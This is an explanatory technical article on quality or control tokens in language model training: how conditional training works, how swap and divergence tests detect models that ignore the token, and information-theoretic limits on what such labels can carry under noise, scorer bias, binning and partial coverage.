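# Quality tokens in language model training, and when models ignore them

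## What a quality token is and how to tell whether a model uses it

A quality token is a special token or short label that developers place in a language model's training text to state how good the nearby text is. "Good" can mean well written, safe, or highly rewarded. Some papers call these tokens control tokens or reward tokens. After training, a user puts the label for good text at the start of the input, and the model continues from there. When the method works, the output resembles the training text that carried that label. When it fails, the model writes much the same thing under every label, which a user who only tries the "good" label can easily miss.

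### From a score to a token

A language model estimates how probable a sequence of tokens is, a token being a word or a piece of one. It learns by next-token prediction. As Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, training on a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T minimises

−log p(x) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The prefix is the text before the next token, including any prompt. The sum doesn't distinguish good writing from bad, so a model trained on forum posts learns to insult people about as often as insults appear in the posts. Developers can delete the bad text, but on two of the three tasks in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), this filtering reduced the model's general ability more than any other method tested. They can instead keep the bad text and mark it with quality tokens.

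The marks come from a scorer, which can be a classifier, a fixed rule or a reward model (a model trained to predict what people prefer). Korbak and colleagues used a toxic comment classifier for one task, a personal information detector for another and a Python style checker for the third. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each document on five axes, including expertise and factual accuracy, and derived an overall score from 1 to 5.

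The example below is a comment about a kettle, with invented toxicity scores. A sentence that scores under 0.01 gets the token *good*.

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Quality token |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle boils a litre in three minutes. | 0.0004 | *good* |
| Only an idiot would pay full price for it. | 0.93 | *bad* |
| The lid lifts off for cleaning. | 0.0003 | *good* |

The text that goes into training then reads:

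> *good* The kettle boils a litre in three minutes. *bad* Only an idiot would pay full price for it. *good* The lid lifts off for cleaning.

The table reflects several choices, including how much text each token covers. With one token for the whole document, the comment would get *bad* because its average score is 0.31, and two harmless sentences would count as examples of toxic writing. Two tokens and a threshold are the simplest arrangement, but a developer can divide the range of scores into more bins, each with its own token. Cui and colleagues map their five scores to the labels low, medium-low, medium, medium-high and high, written as ordinary text.

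The scorer also makes mistakes. Some are random label noise, but others are systematic. For example, a classifier that penalizes the word "idiot" will also assign *bad* to a sentence criticizing the insult. A model can learn this pattern as readily as any other, and it then learns to associate *bad* with the presence of the word.

### Conditional training and inference

Conditional training is ordinary next-token training on text to which developers have added quality tokens. Write xᵢ for the i-th segment of a document (here a sentence) and cᵢ for its token. Korbak and colleagues maximise

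log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ),

where π is the model. The chain rule of probability splits this into two terms for each segment:

log π(cᵢ | all earlier text and tokens) + log π(xᵢ | all earlier text and tokens, cᵢ).

The left-hand term trains the model to predict a segment's label before seeing the segment, and the right-hand term trains it to write the segment given the label. The formula contains no reward. Given the label *good*, a perfectly trained model would reproduce the distribution of training text labeled *good* after similar prefixes. The objective does not train it to write anything better than that text.

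Some versions drop the guessing term. Cui and colleagues keep it in pretraining but drop it in supervised fine-tuning (later training on example conversations), where they put the label in the system message. The model receives no loss on this opening instruction, so it reads the label without learning to predict it.

At inference the user supplies *good* followed by any prompt, such as "The kettle", and samples the continuation token by token. A model trained on both tokens can also generate them itself, and a *bad* in the middle of a paragraph would steer everything after it. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation in their toxicity runs.

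### CTRL and the step to rewards

The design goes back to *CTRL*, in which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, with labels they called control codes. Most of these labels had nothing to do with quality. A survey, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), counts *CTRL* among the earliest studies in its field, though smaller models had already conditioned on explicit attributes. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace that approach to work by Ficler and Goldberg in 2017.

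The codes came from structure already in the data. Wikipedia had one code, Project Gutenberg's books had another, and individual Reddit forums had their own. Every training sequence began with the code for its domain, so the model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text given its code, instead of p(x). Given the opening "A knife", CTRL wrote a frightening scene with the horror code and a four-star product review with the Amazon reviews code.

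The closest thing in CTRL to a quality token is the rating from 1.0 to 5.0 that could follow the review code. The model praised a hair product when given 5.0 and complained about a flimsy phone case when given 1.0. However, the rating records how satisfied the customer was, and a one-star review can be excellent prose. The samples are also only illustrations, with no measured success rate.

Labels that stand for reward followed soon after. Decision Transformer (2021) gave a control policy the total future reward the user wanted as an input, Quark (2022) used reward tokens in fine-tuning, and Korbak and colleagues added the labels *good* and *bad* to pretraining data. Cui and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, now apply the method to models already trained on 18 trillion tokens.

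### Insensitivity and the swap test

A model is insensitive to its quality token when changing the token barely changes the distribution of text the model generates, with everything else held fixed, including the prompt, sampling temperature, length limit and model parameters. Insensitivity is a matter of degree and depends on the prompt. For example, a model may respond strongly to the token when the prompt is empty, but hardly at all when the prompt already contains three sentences of a quarrel.

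The definition leads directly to the swap test, which compares the outputs, or their scores, that a model generates from the same prompts under different tokens. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) give a clear example, using a label for length instead of quality. They fine-tuned BART-base, a small model that turns one text into another, to write headlines for news articles under the code "short" or "long", then generated a headline for every test article under both codes. The generated headlines matched the code 89.6% of the time when it agreed with the length of the article's real headline, and 64.1% of the time when it contradicted that length.

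The sum of those two rates shows how much the model used the code. A model that ignored the code would write the same mix of short and long headlines under both codes, so its share of short headlines under "short" and its share of long headlines under "long" would add up to 100%. If the model always followed the code, the sum would be 200%. The observed sum is 153.7%, so the model did use the code, and switching it from "short" to "long" raised the share of long headlines by about 54 percentage points of a possible 100.

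Errors in the scorer carry over into the results of a swap test. Korbak and colleagues scored their samples with the same scorers that had labelled the training text, which was a natural choice but cannot reveal a systematic scorer error. If the classifier only reacts to "idiot", a model that avoids the word but still writes contemptuous text will pass. A different scorer, or human readers, would detect the contempt.

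### Why a clean result under "good" is not enough

The swap test has to measure the model's output under both tokens, because a low rate of bad text under *good* does not show that the model uses the token. Korbak and colleagues report an average toxicity of 0.0011 for their conditionally trained model under *good*, against 0.0141 for a model trained in the standard way. This compares two models, whereas insensitivity is defined by comparing two tokens in one model. If the conditionally trained model had also been given cleaner data or an extra round of fine-tuning, it might write clean text under every token.

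Suppose that 2% of the training text is bad, that 90% of the text carries *good*, and that the model produces bad text 0.2% of the time under *good*. A model that fits its training data must produce bad text 2% of the time overall when the two tokens appear in their usual proportions. Its rate under *bad*, r, must therefore satisfy 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × r = 2, which gives r = 18.2%. If the measured rate under *bad* is near 18%, the model is using the token. If it is also 0.2%, the model has improved overall and is ignoring the token.

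The indirect evidence is still fairly strong in Korbak and colleagues' case. Both models learned from the same documents, so a model that ignored its tokens should have imitated the whole mixture and ended up near 0.0141. The inference is weaker if the two models differ in anything besides the tokens.

Cui and colleagues took two precautions against this confusion. They gave the baseline model the same labels at evaluation, because the word "high" at the top of a page might help any model a little. They also ran their labelled model without a label, and its scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks stayed close to the baseline's. So the model had not simply become better overall, at least on those benchmarks. The comparison is between a label and no label, though. Finding out whether "high" and "low" lead to different output requires swapping one label for the other.

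### Three finer tests

With more than two score bins, a sweep shows more than a single swap. The experimenter requests each bin in turn, measures the average score of the output and plots the measured score against the requested one. A flat line means the model is insensitive to the token. The line might also climb from low to medium and then level off, which would mean the model distinguishes terrible text from decent text but not decent text from the best. A swap between the two extremes would hide this. The same plot works for return-to-go, the total future reward requested of a control policy, which is a number on a continuous scale.

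Another test needs no scorer and no sampling of whole texts. It compares the model's next-token distributions under two tokens after the same prefix, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵥ π(v | *good*, prefix) log [π(v | *good*, prefix) / π(v | *bad*, prefix)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. Take the second kettle sentence at the point where the model has read "Only an", and suppose that "idiot" has probability 0.02 under *good* and 0.30 under *bad*. If all other continuations count as one outcome, D is about 0.28 nats (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). A few letters further on, at "Only an idi", both tokens make the rest of the word almost certain and D falls to nearly nothing.

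Small values of D add up over a text. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each step along texts sampled under *good*, so 0.01 nats per token becomes a full nat over a hundred tokens. A large D shows that the model uses the quality token, but not that it uses it correctly, because the value may come from an unwanted difference, such as one in punctuation.

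CTRL describes a similar test. Keskar and colleagues used Bayes' rule, p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c), to find which code best explains a given text. If p(x | c) is the same for every code, p(c | x) equals the prior p(c), and the codes have no effect. Applied to quality tokens, the method would check whether good text is more probable under *good* than under the other tokens. It would need many texts, because a small change to a single text can change the result. Keskar and colleagues found that adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed which forums ranked highest.

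The remaining test requires a second training run. The experimenter randomly shuffles the labels across the training segments and trains an otherwise identical model. Each token appears as often as before but is no longer related to the text it labels. Any difference the swap test finds in this control model is noise from sampling or training, so the real model must show a larger difference to count as using the token. The experimenter can also compare the two models' losses. If the model trained with true labels predicts the text no better than the control, it has gained nothing from the labels.

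### Three causes of insensitivity

Two models can fail the swap test equally badly but need opposite fixes, so it helps to distinguish whether the token is redundant, the model failed to learn to use it, or the input is unfamiliar.

**A redundant token** carries little information that the prefix lacks. Castillo and colleagues give a toy example in which a corpus mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, and a model without labels has to infer the source from what it has read so far. After a few Reddit-like sentences, the source is clear and a "Reddit" label would add nothing. They write the information the label adds as I(Y; F | C), the conditional mutual information between the continuation Y and the label F given the prefix C. This is how much the label can lower the best achievable loss. When it is close to zero, a model that ignores the label is predicting correctly, and more training of the same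 kind will not make it use the label.

Chai and colleagues measured the overlap between article text and headline length in their data. A classifier that saw only the article guessed whether its headline was long or short with 73% accuracy, against 64% for always guessing the more common answer. Niche topics were associated with short headlines, and the names of large news outlets with long ones. Noisy labels and badly chosen bins also lead models to ignore the token. If chance decides many of the labels, or if two neighbouring bins hold much the same text, the token carries little information. Castillo and colleagues reduce redundancy in the data by splicing documents together, so that the prefix predicts less of what follows and the label is more useful to the model.

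**A failure to learn** means that the model has not picked up information the labels contain. Low coverage (a small share of training text with a token), a rare token, or a short run can cause it. Newly added tokens take time to learn even without these problems. When Korbak and colleagues introduced *good* and *bad* only in fine-tuning, alignment and general ability both dropped notably over the first 100 million tokens, even though the new tokens had starting values close to the average of the existing vocabulary.

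A separate classifier can distinguish this case from redundancy. The classifier predicts the label from the prefix alone, then from the prefix and the continuation together. If adding the continuation makes the prediction much more accurate, the label carries information about the text that the prefix does not. If the language model's next-token distributions under *good* and *bad* are still the same on such text, the problem is in training.

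**An unfamiliar input** combines a token and a prompt in a way that was rare in training. The model responds to the token on text like its training data but stops responding on the prompts that matter. In the kettle example, an offensive sentence always follows *bad*, so *good* precedes an insult only when the scorer makes a mistake. An adversarial test uses this rare combination, since the user asks for *good* and then supplies a prompt designed to draw out abuse. The headline model's fall from 89.6% to 64.1% follows the same pattern. Redundancy makes the problem worse because the better the prefix predicts the label, the fewer training examples show the two in conflict, and such a conflict is usually the reason for using a quality token.

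A model can sometimes follow a token even when the combination of token and prompt is rare in its training data. In a single sample, CTRL was given the code for a politics forum and a prompt that began in French, and it continued with a political post in French, although Keskar and colleagues had found no such combination in the training data.

Chai and colleagues tried to repair their data in two ways, and the results suggest that how well a model follows a code does not depend only on how predictable the code is from the context. Resampling the training set so that rare combinations of context and code appeared more often made the code almost unpredictable from the context, yet control hardly improved, with accuracy on headlines rising from 78.0% to 79.0%. In the other method, they had a first model write new outputs for each context under every other code, kept those that a classifier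 or rule confirmed, and retrained on the enlarged set. This left the headline code somewhat more predictable from the article than resampling had, but it raised accuracy to 82.5% on headlines, and from 76.5% to 87.1% on writing sentences for meta-reviews of scientific papers. Repeating the few existing examples of rare combinations was evidently not enough, and better control required new ones.

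## Theory: how much information a quality token carries

A quality token lowers a language model's loss only if it helps the model predict the text, and information theory gives an upper limit on how much it can help. The derivation of that limit uses textbook identities, and the later worked examples use invented inputs. Neither is taken from a published study of quality tokens.

### The bound

Write X₁, …, X_T for the tokens of a text, Pₜ for the prefix before position t, and C for the quality token. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The lowest average loss that any model can reach at position t is H(Xₜ | Pₜ) without the quality token and H(Xₜ | Pₜ, C) with it. The difference is the most the token can save at that position:

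H(Xₜ | Pₜ) − H(Xₜ | Pₜ, C) = I(Xₜ; C | Pₜ).

This is the conditional mutual information that Castillo and colleagues use, with different letters. The chain rule adds up the savings over the whole text X:

Σₜ I(Xₜ; C | Pₜ) = I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ K,

where K is the number of different quality tokens. The last step is an equality only when all K tokens are equally common.

Two equally common tokens can therefore save at most 1 bit per text, however long the text is. In a 1,000-token document, that is 0.001 bit per token. The documents in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity runs averaged about 1,700 tokens (3.32 billion tokens in 1.95 million documents), so a single balanced label per document would have saved at most 0.0006 bit per token. If only 5% of texts are bad, the maximum saving, H(C), falls to 0.286 bit per text. A developer watching the training loss would hardly notice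 whether the model had learned such a token.

A small saving is compatible with a large change in behaviour, though. The mutual information is an average over the tokens of how far each one moves the distribution of text:

I(X; C) = Σ_c p(c) D( p(x | c) ‖ p(x) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With perfect labels and 5% bad text, D is log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits for *bad* and log₂(1/0.95) = 0.07 bit for *good*. Asking for *good* removes all of the bad text, yet it barely moves the model from what it would write with no label, because nearly all the text was good already. Asking for *bad* moves it a long way, but this token accompanies only one text in twenty, so it adds little to the average.

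### Where in the text the saving falls

Mutual information is symmetric, so the saving at position t also equals H(C | Pₜ) − H(C | Pₜ, Xₜ), the amount by which the next token reduces uncertainty about the label. The total savings after a given prefix therefore cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the label. That uncertainty is 0.47 bit if a reader of the prefix could be 90% sure of the label, and 0.08 bit at 99%.

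Suppose that half of all documents are good, and that spelling mistakes are the only sign of quality, appearing in nine out of ten sentences of a bad document and one out of ten of a good one. The label then saves 0.53 bit on the first sentence, 0.21 bit on the second and 0.12 bit on the third, a total of 0.86 of the 1 bit available. If a user supplies a three-sentence prompt, the label can therefore save at most 0.14 bit, on average, on the rest of the document.

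Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, describe the same situation from the side of a model that receives no label. They write its prediction of an output y from a prompt x as an average over the possible labels j:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) p(j | x).

(They write an integral, but their labels are discrete.) When the prompt determines the label, one of the weights p(j | x) is close to 1, and the predictions with and without the label are nearly the same. In their experiments on artificial languages, training with labels lowered the average loss only when the model also received the labels at test time. This is what one would expect from the bound, since the reduction in loss comes from information in the label, and a model can't use a label it doesn't see.

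Labelling each sentence raises the maximum possible saving. With a token before each of n sentences, the total saving is at most the joint entropy H(C₁, …, Cₙ), which can be as high as n log₂ K. If sentence quality is independent, a document of 50 sentences with 20 tokens each could save up to 50 bits, or 0.05 bit per token, when good and bad sentences are equally common, and up to 14.3 bits when 5% are bad. But if every document is good or bad throughout, the first label determines the other 49, and the joint entropy equals that of a single label. Sentence labels carry more information only to the extent that quality varies within documents. Korbak and colleagues found that labels on segments (sentences, or lines of code) worked substantially better than coarser ones.

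### What the token does to the next word

The bound gives an average over all texts. To see what the token should do after a particular prefix, write the joint probability of a continuation x and the label *good* in two ways:

p(x | prefix) p(*good* | prefix, x) = p(*good* | prefix) p(x | prefix, *good*).

Dividing gives Bayes' rule for quality tokens:

p(x | prefix, *good*) = p(x | prefix) · p(*good* | prefix, x) / p(*good* | prefix).

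A perfectly trained model given *good* therefore takes its unlabelled prediction and multiplies the probability of each possible next word by a ratio. The ratio is above 1 if the word makes a good label more likely, and below 1 if it makes one less likely.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used this identity to steer an existing model without retraining it. They trained a separate classifier to read an unfinished text and predict the probability that the finished text would have the wanted attribute, then multiplied the language model's probabilities by its output. The classifier has to predict because the scorer labels the whole text, including words not yet written. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) calls this probability the expected attribute probability. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with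 length. A conditionally trained model has no separate classifier and must learn the product from labelled text alone.

Because of this lookahead, a label can change words with no obvious connection to it. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet with a line whose tenth syllable rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, the steered model wrote "pretty" and then "clear". Writing "clear" immediately would have put the rhyme on the eighth syllable, which was too early. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", but it made a correct ending more likely.

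The same test shows how far a trained model can fall short of the identity. Yang and Klein compared their method with a model fine-tuned on text labelled for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. Perfect versions of the two would produce text from the same distribution. Given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the steered model produced a correct second line 44% of the time and the fine-tuned one 21%, while the original model never did. The comparison isn't quite even, since the steered model used three separate classifiers and the fine-tuned model had to learn all three properties together. Both learned from samples of GPT-2's ordinary writing, which contained practically no correct couplets. The steered model could combine the three properties without having seen them together, which was evidently harder for the fine-tuned model.

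Suppose a model trained with one label per sentence is given a harmless prompt, "The kettle". An insulting word follows 0.1% of the time, and the sentence ends up labelled *good* with probability 0.981 after an ordinary word and 0.02 after an insulting one. Then p(*good* | prefix) is 0.98, and asking for *good* cuts the chance of an insult from 0.1% to 0.002%. The ratio can never exceed 1 / p(*good* | prefix), which is 1.02 here, so the probability of any ordinary word can rise by at most 2% in relative terms.

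The same token changes the model's prediction much more on a hostile prompt. Suppose the prompt is several sentences of a quarrel, and the next sentence begins with an insult 90% of the time and calmly otherwise. Suppose also that this sentence is labelled *good* with probability 0.002 if it begins with an insult and 0.5 if it begins calmly, so that p(*good* | prefix) is 0.052. Conditioning on *good* then raises the share of calm openings from 10% to 96.5% and lowers the share of insults to 3.5%. This prediction diverges from the unlabelled one by about 3 bits, compared with 0.001 bit on the harmless prompt.

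The result is different if the label covers the whole document. The quarrel in the prompt already determines the score, so the document will be labelled *bad* even if every later sentence is polite. If random errors label 1% of such documents *good*, the probability of *good* is 0.01 whatever comes next. The ratio is therefore 1 for every word, and the insults stay at 90%. If the scorer never erred, p(*good* | prefix) would be zero and the identity would not apply. No training text would combine *good* with such a prefix, so the output would depend on how the model happened to generalise.

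| Prompt | What the label covers | Insults without a label | Insults under *good* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The next sentence | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Hostile | The next sentence | 90% | 3.5% |
| Hostile | The whole document | 90% | 90% |

So a model that ignores *good* on a hostile prompt may just be reproducing its training data. Even with sentence labels, the second row describes a perfect model, and a real model may not match it. If hostile passages make up 1% of the text, and a good sentence follows them about 5% of the time, then only one sentence in 2,000 shows the model a civil response to hostility.

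Comparing two tokens gives a related formula, which applies directly to the swap test:

p(x | prefix, *good*) / p(x | prefix, *bad*) = (odds of *good* after x) / (odds of *good* before x).

Anything the good and bad texts share cancels out of this ratio. *GeDi* (2020), another method for steering a model, relies on this. A model trained on film reviews with sentiment labels tends to write words such as "cinematic" under either label, because its training text is about films. Comparing its predictions under the two labels removes the preference for film words and leaves the difference in sentiment.

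### Random label noise

So far the labels have been correct, or nearly so. If mistakes happen by chance and do not depend on the text, the effect on the training data is simple. As Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, show, the text (in their case, an image) that carries a given noisy label follows a mixture of the true classes:

p(x | labelled *good*) = p(truly good | labelled *good*) p(x | truly good) + p(truly bad | labelled *good*) p(x | truly bad).

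Suppose that 5% of the text is bad and that 10% of the labels are flipped at random. Of every 1,000 texts, 950 are good and 50 are bad. The label *good* goes to 855 of the good texts and 5 of the bad ones, so bad text makes up 5/860, or 0.58%, of the text labeled *good*. The label *bad* goes to 45 bad texts and 95 good ones, so only 32% of the text labeled *bad* is bad. The flips reduce the information that the label carries about quality from 0.286 bit to H(0.14) − H(0.1) = 0.115 bit.

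| Labels flipped | Bad text under *good* | Bad text under *bad* | Information about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.286 bit |
| 1% | 0.05% | 84% | 0.243 bit |
| 10% | 0.58% | 32% | 0.115 bit |
| 25% | 1.7% | 14% | 0.037 bit |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Label noise does far more damage to the rarer token. With 10% of labels flipped, asking for *good* still cuts the rate of bad text from 5% to less than an eighth of that, which may satisfy a developer. But the swap test shows a gap of only about 32 percentage points between the tokens, compared with 100 for clean labels. The damage is worse when bad text is rarer. If 0.5% of the text is bad, the same flip rate means that only 4% of the text labelled *bad* is really bad, and the token's information falls from 0.045 bit with clean labels to 0.013 bit.

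The noise also means that the prefix can outweigh the token. Suppose the label describes a document whose quality is the same throughout, and the prefix alone makes it 99% likely that the document is bad. If labels were never wrong, a *good* label would make it certain that the document is good. With 10% of labels flipped, a good document is nine times as likely as a bad one to be labelled *good*, so the label raises the odds that the document is good from 1:99 to 1:11. A perfect model would still continue it as a bad document 92% of the time. With 1% flipped, the odds would be even. A model trained on noisy labels therefore correctly learns to rely less on the label when the text contradicts it, even though that is when users most want the label to work.

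Na and colleagues found a similar shift in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In their two-class example, a label is right 80% of the time. When the image is still mostly noise, the best prediction gives the two classes weights close to 0.8 and 0.2. When little noise remains, the image shows which class it belongs to and the label hardly matters. As long as labeling errors have not made the labels indistinguishable, these changing weights can be used to recover what the model would have learned from clean labels. Fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 do not recover it. The method needs an estimate of how often each kind of label is wrong, which existing techniques can produce from the imperfectly labeled data alone.

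### Systematic scorer error

The calculation changes if the errors depend on the text. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes label noise in general with a matrix T(X), in which each entry is the probability of an assigned label given a true class and the input X. For random noise, the matrix is the same for every input. For a scorer with a systematic bias, the matrix depends on the input, and if the scorer is a fixed classifier, every entry is 0 or 1.

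This matters for the bound because the text fully determines the label a fixed classifier assigns. H(C | X) is therefore zero, and I(X; C) equals the full entropy of the label, however inaccurate the classifier is.

A scorer can have the same error rates as in the last example but make systematic errors. For example, it might assign *bad* to 90% of the bad text and 10% of the good text, where the good text it mislabels always mentions a particular religion. The proportions of truly bad text are the same as before, 0.58% under *good* and 32% under *bad*, so the label still carries 0.115 bit about quality. But it now carries 0.584 bit about the text in total, about twice as much as a perfect label would, and the remaining 0.469 bit is about the religion.

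A model trained on these labels will respond strongly to the token, so it will do very well on a swap test that only checks whether the output changes. But when given *good*, the model will also avoid writing about that religion, because none of the harmless text about it was labelled *good*. Systematic error like this changes what the token means but, unlike random noise, doesn't make it weaker. Averaging several independent ratings of each text would reduce the random noise but not a bias that all the ratings share.

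### Score bins

With a numerical score, the developer also has to decide how many bins to use. A simple model shows what more bins can buy. Let the score and the true quality both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Divide the texts by score into K equally large bins. The mean true quality in the top bin is then

r · K · φ(z),

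where z is the score that a fraction 1/K of the texts exceed and φ is the normal density. The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average text.

| Bins | Mean quality in the top bin | With r = 0.5 | Top-bin texts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80r | 0.40 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 1.40r | 0.70 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1.76r | 0.88 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 2.67r | 1.33 | 10,000 |

Going from two bins to five adds 0.60r to the quality a user can request. Going from five to ten adds 0.36r and halves the data labeled with the top token. Improving the scorer can help more than either change. Two bins from a scorer with r = 0.9 reach 0.72, slightly better than five bins from a scorer with r = 0.5.

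A weak scorer also leaves a wide range of quality inside each bin. With ten bins and r = 0.5, true quality within the top bin still has a standard deviation of 0.89, and about one text in six is below the average of the whole corpus. A model that copies the top bin perfectly will produce below-average text about as often. Finer bins can't solve this, because no binning of a score can carry more information about true quality than the score itself. In the normal model, the score carries −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, or 0.21 bit at r = 0.5.

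The bins are not evenly spaced in mean quality. With ten bins, the top two differ by 0.71r but the fifth and sixth by only 0.25r, which at r = 0.5 is an eighth of a standard deviation. In a sweep that requests each bin in turn, even a perfect model would give a curve that is steep at both ends and nearly flat in the middle, so the flat part would not mean that the model had failed to learn the tokens.

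Real scores are often far from normally distributed. Most sentences have toxicity scores very close to zero, like the two harmless sentences about the kettle, which scored 0.0003 and 0.0004. A cut at the median could put these two sentences into different bins, and the token would then mostly record meaningless differences in the classifier's output. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but makes *bad* rare.

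The shortage of data in small bins is less serious than the last column suggests, because a language model does not have to learn each bin from scratch. *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources* (2025) describes two extremes: training a separate model for each label, only on that label's data, and training a single model on all the data with the label as an input. The single model can learn grammar and facts from every bin, and needs the top bin's texts only to learn how they differ from the rest. If that difference is small or subtle, though, 10,000 texts may not be enough to learn it.

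### Coverage

Developers do not need to label every text. Suppose a fraction f of the texts, chosen at random, carry a quality token, and the rest carry an empty label. Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation* that the distribution of text under each quality token does not depend on f, and that the text under the empty label has the same distribution as the whole corpus. The text under *good*, for example, has the same distribution whether the developer labels 90% of the corpus or 1%.

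What does depend on f is how much the labels can save in training. The empty label has no connection with the text, so the average information per text is

f · I(X; C).

With 5% bad text, 10% random flips and 10% coverage, this gives 0.1 × 0.115 = 0.0115 bit per document, or about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token in a 1,000-token document. A perfect optimiser with unlimited data would still find this signal. We can't use information theory to predict how quickly an actual training run will find it. The average probably makes the signal look harder to learn than it is, because the vector that represents a quality token is updated only on texts that contain the token.

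The number of labelled texts can matter more than their share. Su and colleagues allow the labelled share to shrink towards zero as the data grow, provided the number of labelled examples keeps growing. A corpus of 100 million documents with 1% coverage has a million labelled ones, of which about 50,000 are bad. A corpus of 100,000 documents with the same coverage has only about 50 bad ones, which is very few examples for learning what *bad* means.

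Unlabelled texts are useful too. In Su and colleagues' model, all labels share a common component, and each adds its own adjustment. Unlabelled examples help to estimate the common component, which leaves the labelled ones to determine the adjustments. They prove that, with enough unlabelled data, this approach converges to the true labelled distributions faster than training on the labelled examples alone. The error is measured by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. Their proofs and experiments concern diffusion models for images and tables, so the result is at best suggestive for language models.

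All of this holds only if the labelled texts are a random selection, which they often are not. A developer might score web pages and leave books without a label. *Good* would then mean "good, for a web page", and the empty label would partly mean "book". A user who asked for *good* would get web style as well as quality.

### The comparison with posterior collapse

Machine learning has an older example of a model that ignores an input meant to guide it. A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a text x into a vector z, and a decoder, which reconstructs the text from z. Training maximises

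E[log p(x | z)] − D( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over z and p(z) is a fixed prior. The term on the left rewards the decoder for predicting the text well. The term on the right charges the model for every bit of information about the text that the encoder puts into z. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built such a model for sentences, with a decoder that also read the preceding words. In nearly all of their training runs the charge fell to zero. The encoder gave the same distribution over z for every sentence, and the decoder worked as an ordinary language model. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

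Bowman and colleagues argued that the model ignores z because the decoder easily learns, early in training, to predict each word from the words before it, after which little learning signal reaches the encoder. They got the model to use z by introducing the KL penalty gradually and randomly hiding some of the preceding words from the decoder. z carried about 2 nats of information per sentence when they tuned both techniques for a standard decoder, and 15 when they hid all the preceding words.

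Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that the cause goes deeper than a difficulty in training. The average loss of the model is at least

H(X) + E[ D( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) ) ],

and the extra term is positive unless the encoder matches the exact distribution p(z | x), which practical encoders don't. A decoder powerful enough to reach H(X) from the preceding words alone does better without z. Collapse is then the best solution, and perfect optimisation would lead straight to it.

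Part of this applies to quality tokens. A strong language model gets so much information from the prefix that a label for the whole text adds little, just as z added little to the decoder's own context. The account of early learning also applies. A model can learn a lot from neighbouring words before a saving of 0.001 bit per token noticeably affects its loss.

Chen and colleagues' argument depends on a penalty for using z, so it does not apply to quality tokens, which have no such penalty. The scorer fixes the quality token before training begins, and the model receives the token whether or not it uses it. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (Lucas and Verbeek, 2017) makes the same point about a modified autoencoder for images. It adds a simpler decoder that must predict each pixel from z alone, which forces the encoder to put information into z. Using an informative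 z can only help the main decoder, however powerful that decoder is, because H(X | Z) ≤ H(X).

The inequality is the same with C in place of Z. It also holds in Korbak and colleagues' version of conditional training, where the model must predict the token too. The lowest possible total loss there is H(C) + H(X | C). The H(C) term is present whether or not the model uses the token afterwards, so ignoring the token cannot reduce the loss. If a token carries information that the prefix lacks and the model still ignores it, the cause is a failure to learn.

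Bowman and colleagues' remedy of hiding preceding words might therefore help a model learn a quality token, but the potential benefit is smaller than it was for z. An encoder can put as much information into z as helps the decoder, while a choice between two quality tokens can carry at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, about the text they label. The remedy also made predictions much worse in their experiment, where hiding all of the words raised the loss per sentence on test data from 101 to 125 nats.

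## Experiments on artificial languages

With real text, nobody knows exactly how much a quality token should change a model's output, so when a model ignores the token, it is hard to tell whether the token is redundant or the model has failed to learn how to use it. In an artificial language, the experimenter writes the rules that produce the text, and so knows what each label means and how often it is right. Published experiments of this kind have used labels for grammar, usefulness and reliability rather than quality, so their results apply only partly to quality tokens.

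### A grammar with five hidden choices

Higuchi and colleagues generated text from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. The program starts with a single symbol and, at each of five levels, replaces every symbol with two or three symbols of the next level. Where several rules apply, it picks one at random. The symbols left after the fifth round are the text, which therefore has between 32 and 243 tokens.

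Each level has two candidate rule sets, and a fair coin toss determines which one a text uses. Five tosses select one of 32 grammars, and the labels record the results. In a smaller example with two levels, the labels 0 and 1 leave only four possible texts: 0001, 00101, 11101 and 111101.

The models were 12-layer transformers with Meta's LLaMA architecture. Higuchi and colleagues trained versions that received labels for none, one, three or all five of the levels, so the labels could carry at most 0, 1, 3 or 5 bits about a text. A neutral mask token filled every unused label position, which kept the inputs the same length. In a random half of the training texts, masks replaced all the labels. The loss covered only the text and its end marker, so the models were not trained to predict the labels.

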